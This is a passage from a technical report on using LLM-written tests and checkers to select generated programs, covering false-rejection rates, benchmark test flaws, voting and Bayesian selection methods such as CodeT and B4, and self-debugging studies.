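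The screen also made the final answers worse on balance, with three fewer wrong answers but seven fewer correct ones. Two models and 64 tasks gave 128 cases. Choosing the first program that compiled gave 116 correct answers and 12 wrong ones. Choosing the first program that passed the screen gave 109 correct answers and nine wrong ones, and in the other ten cases no program passed. A screen would probably be more useful with weaker models, which produce more wrong programs to remove.

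Usami and colleagues examined the 63 rejections in the first group to find out why correct programs failed. Nine had passed their own tests but had too few usable assertions. The other 54 had failed their own tests. When the researchers replaced each of these 54 programs with the benchmark's reference solution and ran the same tests, 53 of the reference solutions also failed. So the fault was probably in the tests or in how the screen ran them, although a few tests may have relied on other parts of the original program.

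For 23 of the 54, the tests failed before they checked any result. They tried to import the function from a file with a name such as `solution`, but the prompt had not specified a file name, and the screen ran the program and its tests together. When Usami and colleagues made each program available under the name its tests used, 22 of the 23 passed.

Applying this fix to every program cut rejections of correct Qwen3.8-Flash-Next programs from 43 to 23 in the first group and from 34 to 20 in the second. It also let one more wrong program through. The number of correct answers returned did not change. In the first group, this was because every recovered program was for a task that already had a correct program to return.

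Another 29 of the 54 programs failed an assertion, and fixing the import doesn't help when the assertion itself is wrong. When run on the reference solution, 28 sets of tests still failed an assertion. The reference solution disagreed with 34 of their 129 assertions. Two of these differences were small enough to count as rounding, and three involved inputs that the task didn't allow, which left 29 real disagreements.

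In one set of tests, the function had to add the character codes of the capital letters in "woArBld". The correct total is 131, which is 65 for A plus 66 for B. The test required 213, as if the lowercase r were a capital R, which has the code 82. Two other sets of tests required `rounded_avg(1, 2)` to return both "0b1" and "0b10", so no ordinary function could pass them.

These tests require the model to work out the correct answer for each input. A checker for a constraint problem usually doesn't, because it can test an answer against the rules without a reference solution. That removes one source of false rejections, but the checker can still contain a wrong rule.

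Similar problems appear in larger projects. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2026), in *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?*, had older models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, write tests for six Java projects. Nearly 20% of the tests did not compile, and almost 43% did not pass. Some failures may have exposed real bugs, but most were probably mistakes in the tests, since the code was already in use. Chu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation*, reviewed 178 publications and found that feedback from compiling and running tests helps make them executable. Ensuring that the tests expect the correct results remains an open problem.

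### Tests written from a specification

When a problem statement leaves out a rule, a language model has to guess it. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) studies how much a list of the missing rules improves the model's tests. One task is to write a function that limits a number to the range from `lo` to `hi`, but the short description doesn't mention that the function must report an error if `lo` is greater than `hi`.

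Two Claude models wrote 48 programs for eight such tasks, and 30 of them were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote the same number of tests for each program under several prompts.

| What the test writer received | Wrong programs caught |
|---|---|
| Description only | 0 of 30 |
| Description and an instruction to plan the cases first | 2 of 30 |
| Description and a reminder to test invalid inputs and edge cases | 18 of 30 |
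| Description and the full rules as a paragraph | 27 of 30 |
| Description and the full rules as a list, with one test per rule | 30 of 30 |

Haeri and Ghelichi measured false rejections on three other functions with less obvious behavior. Tests written with the reminder rejected correct code in 33% of checks, while tests written from the rules never did. One function converts a positive number to a spreadsheet column name. All three sets of tests written with the reminder required an error for 0, although the rules covered only positive numbers and the reference program returned an empty string.

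Mutation testing, a common way to measure the strength of tests, did not reveal this problem. It makes small changes to a correct program and counts how many of the faulty versions the tests catch. The tests written with the reminder caught 95.9% of them, slightly more than the 93.9% caught by the tests written from the rules. On one task, the tests written with the reminder scored higher because they required "1h 0m 0s" where the correct answer was "1h", which made them reject every faulty version along with the correct program.

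Only one of the two testers knew the missing rules, so it unsurprisingly caught more errors. Knowing the rules also reduced false rejections, which is the more useful result because making a checker stricter normally increases them.

Haeri and Ghelichi later repeated the tests with six test writers, using the 30 wrong programs and the 18 correct ones. In each cell, the first figure is for the reminder and the second for the list of rules.

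| Test writer | Wrong programs caught | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 73% / 93% | 89% / 67% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80% / 100% | 56% / 44% |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 77% / 100% | 67% / 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% / 100% | 56% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% / 100% | 11% / 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50% / 100% | 0% / 0% |

The rules never made either rate worse, but the weakest models still misapplied them. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because with only the reminder, Sonnet's tests caught 18 of the 30 wrong programs in the main experiment but all 30 in this one, where Haeri and Ghelichi accessed the model through a different service.

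Users often don't write such rules, so a system might ask a language model to infer them. When Sonnet derived the rules from the descriptions, its tests caught 47% of the wrong programs and rejected no correct ones. When the prompt asked for error and boundary conditions, the tests caught all the wrong programs but rejected 33% of the correct ones. One derived rule required Roman numerals to be in capitals, so a test rejected a program for accepting "iv".

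CP-SynC's rewriting of the problem statement carries a similar risk. If an important rule is missing, asking the user is safer.

The rules didn't help when the original description was complete. On 24 HumanEval tasks, five models wrote 22 wrong programs in 360 attempts. Tests based on the rules caught 13, and tests written with the reminder caught 14. For the three Claude models, both kinds of test rejected 38 of 202 correct programs, or 19%, so a complete description doesn't prevent mistakes in the tests.

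Haeri and Ghelichi also tested what happens when the test writer can see the program. On 24 wrong programs, tests written with the reminder caught seven when the code was hidden and none when it was visible. Tests based on the rules caught all 24 either way. The drop from seven to none supports CP-SynC's decision to hide the candidates from the agents that write checkers.

Councilman and colleagues use a formal specification. Their system, Astrogator, checks programs written in Ansible, a language for configuring computers. The user confirms a precise version of the request, and a verifier then tries to prove that the generated program satisfies it, without relying on a particular test input. On 21 tasks, the verifier confirmed 83% of the correct programs and identified 92% of the incorrect ones. Treating every failed proof as a rejection would therefore discard the other 17% of correct programs.

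### Tests written by people

Tests written by people also accept wrong programs and reject correct ones. HumanEval originally had only a few test inputs per task. In 2023, Jiawei Liu and colleagues released EvalPlus, which added many more and exposed wrong programs that the original tests had accepted. In Usami and colleagues' study, the original tests accepted 489 programs, but 32 of these failed on the added inputs. The 32 included all 24 wrong programs that the screen had accepted.

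A larger test suite can contain mistakes too. Usami and colleagues ran the official solutions for a planned group of tasks on the expanded suite before generating any programs. One solution, meant to find a zero of a polynomial, failed on seven of 788 added inputs because its answers were too inaccurate, so they dropped that group of tasks.

Tests for larger programming tasks often reject correct work. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A language model reads a description of each problem and changes the project's code, and the change counts as correct if it passes the tests from the original human repair. Three experts reviewed each problem before the set was released in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, in which at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems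 that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts.

The audit found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the description did not specify. In one case, the tests imported a function, `get_annotation`, that the human programmer had created but the description never mentioned. A correct repair that used another name failed with an import error, much like the correct programs in Usami and colleagues' study.

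In another 18.8%, the tests covered features missing from the description. One problem came from a code change that fixed three issues, but the description mentioned only one. Models often fixed that issue but failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI found flaws in 59.4% of the problems it audited, but it chose problems that o3 often failed, so this rate is not an estimate for the whole set. The flawed problems number 82, which is at least 16% of all 500.

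OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then found similar faults in it. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Some tests were too strict, while others covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution could pass. For 9.4% of the tasks, insufficient test coverage was the main problem human reviewers chose most often, while OpenAI's review with AI agents put the figure at 4.1%.

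## Using the verdicts of unreliable checkers

A system can use checkers' verdicts in three ways. It can remove any candidate answer that fails a check, count how many checks each candidate passes, or estimate from the whole pattern of passes and failures how likely each candidate is to be correct. The same verdicts can produce a different winner under each method.

### Removing candidates that fail

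Suppose three checkers each reject 25% of correct candidates, about the rate Song and Cohen measured for their weaker language models. If the checkers err independently, a correct candidate passes all three with probability 0.75³, or 42.2%, so a system that requires all three to accept rejects 57.8% of correct candidates. A system that requires only two to accept rejects 15.6%, because at least two checkers must be wrong about the same candidate. If the checkers always err on the same candidates, both systems reject 25%.

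The effect on wrong candidates depends on how thorough the checkers are. The table compares checkers that each accept 20% of wrong candidates with laxer ones that each accept 60%, assuming independent errors.

| Rule | Correct candidates rejected | Wrong candidates accepted, thorough checkers | Wrong candidates accepted, lax checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a single checker | 25.0% | 20.0% | 60.0% |
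| Pass all three | 57.8% | 0.8% | 21.6% |
| Pass at least two | 15.6% | 10.4% | 64.8% |
| Pass at least one | 1.6% | 48.8% | 93.6% |

With thorough checkers, the majority rule reduces both kinds of error. With lax checkers, it lets more wrong candidates through than a single checker does, because most checkers accept a typical wrong candidate. Requiring all three checkers to accept a candidate still removes most wrong ones when checkers are lax, but also more than half of the correct ones.

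### How often the returned answer is correct

Whether a strict rule is worthwhile depends on how many candidates there are. Iyengar gives a formula for a system that returns a random candidate from those the checking accepts, and returns nothing if it accepts none:

```
a = τ p
s = a + f (1 − p)
S = (a / s) (1 − (1 − s)^N)
```

Here p is the probability that a candidate is correct, τ is the probability that the checking accepts a correct candidate, and f is the probability that it accepts a wrong one. The probability that a candidate is both correct and accepted is a, and the probability that it is accepted, correct or not, is s. N is the number of candidates, and S is the probability that the system returns a correct one. The last factor is the probability that at least one candidate is accepted, and a/s is the probability that an accepted candidate is correct, which is the precision from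 the section on majority votes.

If p = 0.3, τ = 0.75 and f = 0.2, then a = 0.225 and s = 0.365, so S is about 46% with three candidates and 61% with ten. S cannot exceed a/s, which is 61.6%, however many candidates the model writes. The table compares this checker with others at the same p. The last two rows use the thorough checkers from the previous table.

| Checking | N = 1 | N = 3 | N = 10 | Ceiling |
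|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checker, τ = 0.75, f = 0.2 | 22.5% | 45.9% | 61.0% | 61.6% |
| No false rejections, τ = 1, f = 0.2 | 30.0% | 56.2% | 68.0% | 68.2% |
| No false acceptances, τ = 0.75, f = 0 | 22.5% | 53.5% | 92.2% | 100% |
| Pass at least two of three | 25.3% | 53.9% | 76.2% | 77.7% |
| Pass all three | 12.7% | 33.2% | 72.6% | 95.8% |

Choosing a candidate at random, without any checker, would be right 30% of the time. With three candidates, the number CP-SynC uses, requiring a candidate to pass all three checks is barely better than that, because often every candidate is rejected and the system has nothing to return. This strict rule does better than the majority rule only with 12 or more candidates.

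When f is zero, false rejections only increase the number of samples needed. To reach a 95% chance of success, the system needs nine candidates if the checker accepts every correct one and 12 if it accepts three quarters of them. When f is positive, false rejections also lower the ceiling, because they remove correct candidates from the accepted group and leave the wrong ones in it. For a given p, the ceiling depends only on the ratio f/τ. In the example, eliminating false rejections would raise the ceiling from 61.6% to 68.2%, and lowering f from 20% to 15% while keeping τ at 75% would have the same effect.

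With a single candidate, the formula reduces to τp, so a filter can never help and any false rejection hurts. Iyengar found this in data from a software agent's repairs on SWE-bench Verified, where another language model estimated the probability that each repair was correct. Returning the agent's only attempt solved 32.5% of the problems, while returning it only if the estimate was at least 0.5 solved 25.1%. Iyengar's planning method, which chooses a threshold from a sample of labelled problems, used no filter for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more. On average, a fixed threshold of 0.5 scored 2.6 points below the best choice in hindsight, and the planning method scored 0.3 points below it.

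The formula treats candidates for the same problem as independent, so if one correct candidate fails, another may pass. But a checker that misreads a requirement can make the same mistake on every candidate. If it numbers the rows of the chessboard wrongly, for example, it rejects every correct arrangement, however many the model produces. A false-rejection rate of 25% could mean that the checker accepts every correct candidate on three quarters of the problems and none on the rest. In that case the ceiling in the example is 0.75 × 68.2%, or 51.1%, and even with f = 0 it is only 75%. Song and Cohen tested each checker on one correct solution per problem, so their rates can't show whether false rejections are independent or concentrated on certain problems.

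### When more samples do harm

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had already described the limit on accuracy. They let models write programs until one passed the original HumanEval or MBPP tests, then ran the accepted programs on EvalPlus's much larger test suites. Weaker models' accepted programs failed the larger suites more often. Even with unlimited sampling, many of these models could not match the accuracy of a single GPT-4o attempt, because their accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's unfiltered ones.

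Iyengar's replication seems to show the opposite, since stronger models' wrong programs were more likely to pass the original HumanEval tests. The share of wrong programs that passed ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both findings can be true because a strong model writes few wrong programs. If Vicuna-7B were right 10% of the time and GPT-4o 90%, and the tests accepted every correct program, about 88% of Vicuna's accepted programs would be correct and 97% of GPT-4o's. A checker's false-acceptance rate therefore depends on the model writing the candidates, and a team that changes that model should measure the rate again.

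In Iyengar's formula, more candidates never reduce the chance of success on a given problem, because returning a wrong answer is no worse than returning nothing. Stroebl and colleagues also considered the case where a wrong answer does harm, such as a bug that someone has to find later. In their simple model of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, 58% of tasks are easy and the rest are hard. The language model solves easy tasks 87% of the time and hard ones 13% of the time, and the tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones.

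The first attempt has a 56% chance of producing a correct program that passes the tests and an 11% chance of producing a wrong one that passes. But a rejection is evidence that the task is hard. The probability that the task is easy drops from 58% to 17% after one rejection and to 3% after two. A third attempt is then more likely to produce a wrong program that passes (21%) than a correct one that passes (15%). If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best policy is to give up after two attempts. If it does ten times as much harm, the system should not attempt the task.

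Stroebl and colleagues regarded false rejections as less of a problem, since one can keep sampling until a correct candidate passes. They acknowledged that a verifier might reject every correct solution, but found it unclear whether this happens in practice. It can happen when tests require a function name missing from the problem description, as some in SWE-bench Verified do. The researchers' experiments could not reveal such cases because their tests had no false rejections, but the researchers expected tests written by language models to introduce some.

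### Counting passes

A system that counts passes returns the candidate that passes the most checks, so a correct candidate can fail a check and still win. Suppose the same thorough checkers as before judge one correct candidate and one wrong one. If the system breaks ties at random, a single checker leads to the correct choice 77.5% of the time, and counting passes over three independent checkers raises this to 92.1%.

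This advantage shrinks as the number of wrong candidates grows, because each one is another chance for a wrong answer to pass by luck. With one correct candidate and nine wrong ones, counting the three checkers' verdicts picks the correct one only 67.8% of the time. *B4* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2024) proves that when the tests stay the same, the accuracy of this rule falls towards zero as wrong programs accumulate. Adding enough correct tests brings the accuracy towards 100%.

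Language models usually write tests in suites, so it also matters whether the system counts the complete suites a program passes or the individual tests. A program passes a suite only if it passes every test, so every correct program fails a suite that contains a wrong test. If each test in a suite of ten has a 5% chance of being wrong, about 40% of suites contain at least one wrong test.

Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation*, compared two ways of using ten test suites to choose among ten programs for each task. On 143 quantum-programming tasks, a random program from GPT-OSS-120B was correct 42.0% of the time. Choosing the program that passed the most complete suites raised this to 48.5%, and choosing the one that passed the most individual tests raised it to 54.1%.

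### Weighing each verdict

A count gives every check the same weight, although some verdicts are much stronger evidence than others. Bayes' rule provides the right weights if the error rates are known. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a candidate is correct divided by the probability that it is wrong:

```
each pass multiplies the odds by      τ / f
each failure multiplies the odds by   (1 − τ) / (1 − f)
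```

Suppose, for illustration, that a checker passes 78% of correct candidates and 40% of wrong ones. A pass then multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by 1.95, and a failure multiplies them by 0.367. A candidate that starts at even odds has a 27% chance of being correct after a single failure. That failure is a good reason to prefer another candidate, but if a system discards such candidates, more than a quarter of those it discards will be correct.

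Two passes and one failure leave the candidate with about a 58% chance of being correct, higher than before any checks, yet a rule requiring three passes would remove it. This calculation assumes that the checkers are independent. If the two that passed it are effectively copies of each other, their passes count only once and the chance drops to 42%. The chance also depends on the starting odds, so if only 30% of candidates are correct, two independent passes and a failure leave a 37% chance.

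Weighing the checkers' verdicts and counting passes rank the candidates in the same order when all the checkers have the same error rates, but the rankings can differ when the error rates do. For example, a strict checker might pass 50% of correct candidates and 5% of wrong ones, while a lenient one passes 95% and 90%. Two candidates that each pass only one of these checkers would tie on passes. But if each was equally likely to be correct or wrong before checking, the one that passes only the strict checker has an 83% chance of being correct, and the one that passes only the lenient checker has a 36% chance.

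Using these weights requires both error rates, but Song and Cohen measured only how often their checkers rejected correct solutions. CP-SynC's selection agents weigh the evidence informally by reading the checkers' code. This can expose an invented rule, but it doesn't establish how much weight a typical failure deserves.

### CodeT: agreement between programs and tests

Without labelled examples, a system can still learn something from the pattern of passes and failures. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, used the same language model to write many programs and many tests, ran every program on every test, and grouped the programs that passed exactly the same tests. The score of a group is

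```
number of programs in the group × number of tests they pass
```

and the system returns any program from the group with the highest score. In their example, the task is to square a number. Two programs both pass tests 1, 2 and 3, for a score of 6, while a third passes tests 2, 3, 4 and 5, for a score of 4. Counting passes would choose the third program, but CodeT chooses one of the first two.

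CodeT assumes that correct programs behave alike, while wrong ones tend to fail in different ways and seldom pass the same set of tests by chance. It also assumes that the model produces programs and tests independently.

Grouping by test results solves part of the counting problem from the start of the report. Two correct N-Queens candidates may return mirror-image solutions, which a count of identical outputs treats as disagreement. If each checker gives both solutions the same verdict, CodeT puts the candidates in the same group, and both add to its score. Suppose two of three checkers number the rows wrongly. A candidate with the same mistake passes those two and scores 2, while a single correct candidate passes only the remaining checker and scores 1. A second correct candidate would raise the correct group's score to 2, a tie.

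With code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, CodeT raised accuracy on HumanEval from 47.0% for a random program to 65.8%. The model wrote 100 programs and up to 500 tests per task, and at least one program was correct on 92.1% of the tasks, so CodeT still missed many tasks for which a correct program was available. Grouping the programs by their outputs and choosing the largest group reached 55.1%. On CodeContests, where correct programs are much rarer, CodeT raised accuracy only from 0.7% to 2.1%.

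Better tests improved results even when the programs stayed the same. With CodeT, InCoder, a weaker model, scored 34.4% on MBPP using its own tests and 50.3% using tests written by code-davinci-002. A team with a limited budget may therefore benefit from having its strongest model write the checkers and a cheaper one write the candidate answers.

CodeT fails when many programs share a mistake. With another early OpenAI model, 53 of the 164 HumanEval tasks had a correct program that was not in the top-scoring group. Chen, Zhang and colleagues attributed about a fifth of these failures to causes such as ambiguous descriptions and untested edge cases, and the rest to the model misunderstanding the task. In one ambiguous task, the program must sort an array in a direction that depends on "sum( first index value, last index value)". Three programs correctly added only those two values and passed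 158 tests, for a score of 474 (3 × 158). Four programs added the whole array and passed only 138 tests, but scored 552 (4 × 138). Selecting the programs that passed the most tests would have given a correct answer here.

### B4: choosing by probability

Multiplying the two counts is a rule of thumb. The B4 study addresses what the best rule would be, using a model in which each program and each test is either correct or incorrect. A correct program passes every correct test and fails every incorrect one, while an incorrect program passes correct tests at one unknown rate and incorrect tests at another. The best choice is the most probable labeling of programs and tests as correct or incorrect, given the observed results.

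With N programs and M tests there are 2^(N+M) possible assignments, but most contradict the results. If a program is right, the right tests must be exactly those it passes, and any other right program must pass the same ones. Chen, Hong and colleagues also label all programs in a group alike, which leaves one assignment per group. They score it with four Beta functions, which give the method its name:

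```
score = B(n1 + 1, m1 − n1 + 1) × B(n0 + 1, m0 − n0 + β)
        × B(nx + α, N − nx + 1) × B(ny + α, M − ny + 1)

B(u, v) = integral from 0 to 1 of  t^(u−1) (1 − t)^(v−1) dt
```

The nx programs in the group pass ny tests. The other programs pass n1 of their m1 runs on the tests assumed to be right, and n0 of their m0 runs on the tests assumed to be wrong. Each Beta function averages over one unknown rate, so no one has to supply it.

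The constants α and β set the *prior*, the expectations held before seeing the results. A large α favours big groups, much as CodeT does. A large β reflects the belief that wrong programs rarely pass wrong tests, because the program would have to make the same mistake as the test. B4 therefore gives a group a lower score if accepting it means assuming many such coincidences.

The worked example for B4 uses the same pattern of results as the CodeT example, plus a fourth program that passes only tests 3 and 4. With α = β = 10, the group of two programs scores 1.20 × 10⁻¹², about ten times the score of the program that passes four tests. B4 therefore makes the same choice as CodeT here, but separates the groups more clearly.

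The study used five language models and three benchmarks, and left out problems on which the programs were all right or all wrong. B4's average relative improvement over CodeT was 6.1% to 7.5%, depending on the prior. On problems where fewer than half of the programs were correct, it was 10.1% to 12.0%. The table gives some results for those harder problems, using the middle of the three priors.

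| Model and benchmark | Random | Counting passes | CodeT | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, HumanEval | 13.0% | 11.1% | 31.4% | 40.0% |
| Codex, HumanEval | 19.2% | 43.2% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| Deepseek-Coder, HumanEval | 24.7% | 33.7% | 30.6% | 31.3% |
| Codex, MBPP | 23.9% | 46.4% | 53.9% | 56.6% |
| Codex, APPS competition problems | 7.0% | 16.2% | 16.0% | 24.0% |

The largest relative gain, 50% over CodeT, came on the APPS competition problems, where few programs were correct. CodeT is weak there because, with many programs, it scores each group roughly in proportion to the group's share of the programs times the number of tests it passes. If 20% of programs are correct and pass three tests, while 16% share a mistake and pass four, the wrong group leads by 0.64 to 0.60, and generating more programs makes that result more certain.

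B4 is optimal only if its assumptions hold, and the most doubtful one is independence. When the same language model misreads a problem while writing both programs and tests, wrong programs regularly pass wrong tests. The prior then makes the correct group seem less likely, because if that group is correct, the wrong programs must have passed the wrong tests by coincidence. Chen, Hong and colleagues acknowledge this, but found that the prior helped more than it hurt on their benchmarks. CP-SynC runs the same risk because one language model writes both its candidates and its checkers.

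The assumption that all correct candidates pass the same tests also fails for constraint problems. The queens problem on a 4 × 4 board has two solutions, and a checker that wrongly requires the first queen to be in the left half of the board accepts one and rejects the other. This would put two correct candidates in different groups. With three candidates and three checkers, as in CP-SynC, there are only nine results to learn from, so the prior would strongly influence the choice.

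### Later methods

Calculating B4's probabilities more exactly rarely changes its choices. B4 labels all the programs in a group alike, although in principle only some of them might be right. *When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection* (Cai, 2026) derives the exact probability that each program is correct under B4's model. Using these probabilities changed none of 2,421 choices made with the standard priors, and none of another 4,035 on separate data. With a wide range of other priors, it changed 85 of 107,600 choices. Four of those changes raised the expected success and five lowered it. Improvements to B4 therefore have to come from better priors or better evidence.

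Cai describes two newer systems. DyB4 adjusts the priors using a small labelled set, and ExPairT-LLM gathers new evidence by asking about pairs of programs. *BACE* (2026) estimates the probability that each program and each test is correct, and updates these estimates as it creates new programs and tests. Unlike B4's model, its model allows a correct program to pass a wrong test by luck. It also uses the worked examples in the problem statement as fixed reference points, which can stop a set of programs and tests from agreeing on the same misreading, as long as the examples cover the misread rule.

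*Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses CodeT's agreement for the opposite purpose, to decide which tests to keep. CodeT is still used as a baseline, but writing so many tests takes a lot of compute. For the longer problems in LiveCodeBench, *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) cut its limit from 500 to 100 tests per problem.

Menet and colleagues question whether such elaborate methods are needed. They found that counting individual passes generally did at least as well as grouping and outperformed B4. One reason is that strict grouping ignores partial agreement, so it often separates near-identical programs. Two programs that agree on 90% of tests have only a 35% chance of agreeing on all of ten independent ones. Giving partial credit for similarity raised CodeT's accuracy with GPT-OSS-120B from 51.3% to 54.1% on the quantum-programming tasks,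 the same accuracy as counting individual passes.

These results conflict with the earlier ones less than they seem to. Menet and colleagues used ten programs per task, while the CodeT and B4 experiments used at least 50, and small groups are less informative. Newer models may also write better tests, and counting passes works well when the tests are good. With only a few candidates, a count of individual passes is probably the best starting point, with unequal weights if labelled problems are available to estimate them.

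Combining verdicts cannot supply a requirement that the problem statement leaves unclear. Menet and colleagues had Qwen3-235B revise its programs over ten rounds, using feedback either from tests it wrote itself or from the official tests. Programs revised with the official tests scored 30.7 points higher on BigCodeBenchHard, which uses many software libraries, and 16.1 points higher on a set of quantum-programming tasks. On LeetCode problems, whose descriptions usually include worked examples, the difference was close to zero. When the researchers added a description of the official tests, with examples, to the quantum-programming tasks, the improvement from revising with self-written tests rose from 3.2 to 7.1 points. Part of that gain comes from revealing what the official tests check, but a user who adds a few worked examples to a request gives the checkers the same kind of help.

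## Testing a complaint before acting on it

Many systems use complaints to rewrite candidates as well as to choose among them. In these systems, a false complaint can lose a candidate votes, and it can also lead the system to rewrite the only correct candidate into a wrong one before the vote.

### When a model obeys its own tests

*Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) measured this damage with four language models from 2024. Each model wrote a program from a description, then wrote ten tests with expected outputs from the same description. If the program failed a test, the model revised the program, for up to two rounds. Some runs gave the model the details of the failed test, and others told it only that the program was wrong. In a third version, the model saw a trace of the variables' values as the program ran, but no verdict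 or expected output, and had to decide for itself whether anything was wrong.

The table shows the share of HumanEval programs that passed EvalPlus's larger test suite before revision and after two rounds of it. For comparison, the second column shows results when the failed tests came from the benchmark itself.

| Model | First program | Benchmark's tests, with details | Own tests, with details | Own tests, verdict only | Trace only |
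|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 92.1% | 85.4% | 86.6% | 88.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0% | 94.5% | 79.3% | 86.6% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8% | 81.7% | 67.1% | 69.5% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7% | 84.1% | 75.6% | 79.3% | 82.3% |

All four models improved their programs when the tests were reliable and made them worse when they used tests they had written themselves. Claude lost the most, a net 16 of 164 programs. About 90% of GPT-4o's expected outputs were right, but only 59% of its ten-test suites were entirely correct, so a correct program would fail at least one test on roughly four tasks in ten. Asking for 20 tests lowered the share of entirely correct suites to 48%.

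In one case, GPT-4o wrote a correct program for a task about finding a position in a list, but one of its tests wrongly gave 1 as the expected answer when the right answer was 4. GPT-4o then reinterpreted the task to fit the test and rewrote the program. When it was given only the program's execution trace, it checked the program step by step and left it unchanged.

Whether it helps to revise programs that fail such tests depends on how many programs were correct to begin with. Suppose the tests fail 40% of correct programs and 80% of wrong ones. If 90% of programs are correct, about four in five that fail are correct, but if 40% are correct, only one in four that fail is. Chen, Tao and colleagues found this pattern in their data. On the harder problems of LiveCodeBench, where most programs that failed were wrong, GPT-4o's score rose from 46.0% to 49.1% when it was told only that its program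 had failed. Claude's score still fell, from 55.8% to 49.3%, when it was given the details of its own failed tests.

CP-SynC lets a modeling agent refuse a checker's feedback, but Song and Cohen did not test that option separately. They did test a version with checkers and no selection agents, and its coverage was lower than that of modeling agents alone (83.7% versus 86.3% with Qwen3-Next, and 66.0% versus 70.0% with Gemini). They attribute this version's poor results to revisions that followed faulty checkers, although differences of this size on 100 problems could be chance. The agent that decides whether a complaint is valid also wrote the candidate, so if it misread the problem, it may refuse a justified complaint because of the same misreading. Evidence from outside the agent would make that decision safer.

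### Running the critic's own repair

When a critic proposes a repair, a computer can test it. Jin and Chen use this idea in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* to reduce the high false-rejection rates they had found. When a critic rejects a program and offers a corrected one, their Fix-guided Verification Filter runs both programs on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the task description.

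| Original program | Proposed repair | What the filter concludes | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| passes | passes, with the same outputs on the extra inputs | the repair was unnecessary | accept |
| passes | fails | the repair broke a working program | accept |
| fails | passes | the complaint was justified | reject |
| fails | fails | the extra tests or the repair may be wrong | use only the benchmark's tests and ask the critic again, up to twice; if that settles nothing, reject |

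The next table gives the averages over five language models.

| Collection | False rejections, before and after | False acceptances, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.8% → 16.3% | 3.7% → 4.6% |
| MBPP | 69.0% → 28.9% | 4.4% → 4.5% |
| QuixBugs | 51.0% → 24.0% | 14.5% → 16.5% |

The filter can only turn rejections into acceptances, so it should never lower the number of false acceptances. But Gemini's false acceptance rate fell from 7.8% to 6.4% on HumanEval and from 11.1% to 10.2% on MBPP. The figures before and after filtering therefore probably come from separate runs, and the small changes in the last column may be mostly noise. The fall in false rejections is far too large to be noise.

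But the filter had access to the benchmark's own tests, which a deployed system lacks. A program labeled correct should pass those tests almost by definition. If a system had them, it could run each program on them and ignore the critic. The results show that good tests can be used to overrule a bad critic, but they are weak evidence of how well the filter would perform with only tests written by a language model.

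In that setting, the third row of the table of cases becomes unreliable. If the critic and the test writer invent the same requirement, a correct program fails the test, its "repair" passes, and the filter confirms a false complaint. Weak tests can make the filter miss a valid complaint, because a buggy program and its repair may give the same outputs on every input tried.

Without an answer key, a system can still use part of the method by running the original and the repair on many inputs and comparing their outputs. If the outputs never differ, the critic has not shown that the alleged fault matters, and keeping the original is reasonable. If they differ on an input, the remaining question is which output is right for that input.

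### Finding an input that separates two candidates

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *S**, use this idea to choose among programs for programming contests. A language model writes 16 programs and revises each for up to two rounds, using the few worked examples in the problem statement. The system then selects one in four steps:

1. A language model writes some test inputs, without expected outputs. The system runs every program on them and groups programs that give the same outputs.
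2. For each pair of groups, the system takes one program from each and asks the language model for inputs on which the two should differ.
3. It runs both programs on those inputs and shows the outputs to the language model, which picks the better program. The winner's group gets a point.
4. The system returns a random program from the group with the most points.

The computer runs the program, so the language model never has to predict what the program will do. The model also doesn't have to work out an expected output from scratch, which Chen, Tao and colleagues' models often got wrong. It still has to recognize which of two outputs fits the problem.

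Li, Cao and colleagues compared this procedure with simpler ones on recent LiveCodeBench problems, using eight programs per problem. Every method first removed programs that failed the worked examples.

| How the system chose among the rest | Average accuracy over four language models |
|---|---|
| At random | 53.8% |
| Most generated tests passed | 55.3% |
| A language model compared the code | 55.7% |
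| Separating inputs | 57.5% |

The paper reports an average of 53.1% for generated tests and concludes that they don't help, but the four results behind that figure average 55.3%. Separating inputs beat the next best method by 0.5 to 2.2 points with all four language models. The researchers ran each experiment once, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

The full system still often chose a wrong program. On the 165 problems of CodeContests, it solved 48.5% with o1-mini, while a perfect selector would have solved 58.2% from the same programs. Some of those losses must come from the model picking the wrong output, and others from pairs of programs for which it never found an input that made their outputs differ. Comparing outputs also can't reveal a mistake that every program shares.

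Removing the judge doesn't solve the problem. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) describes SkyCoder, a variant of S* that needs no worked examples. SkyCoder gives two programs a point each whenever their outputs match. This is again counting agreement, so a wrong program can be selected if many others make the same mistake.

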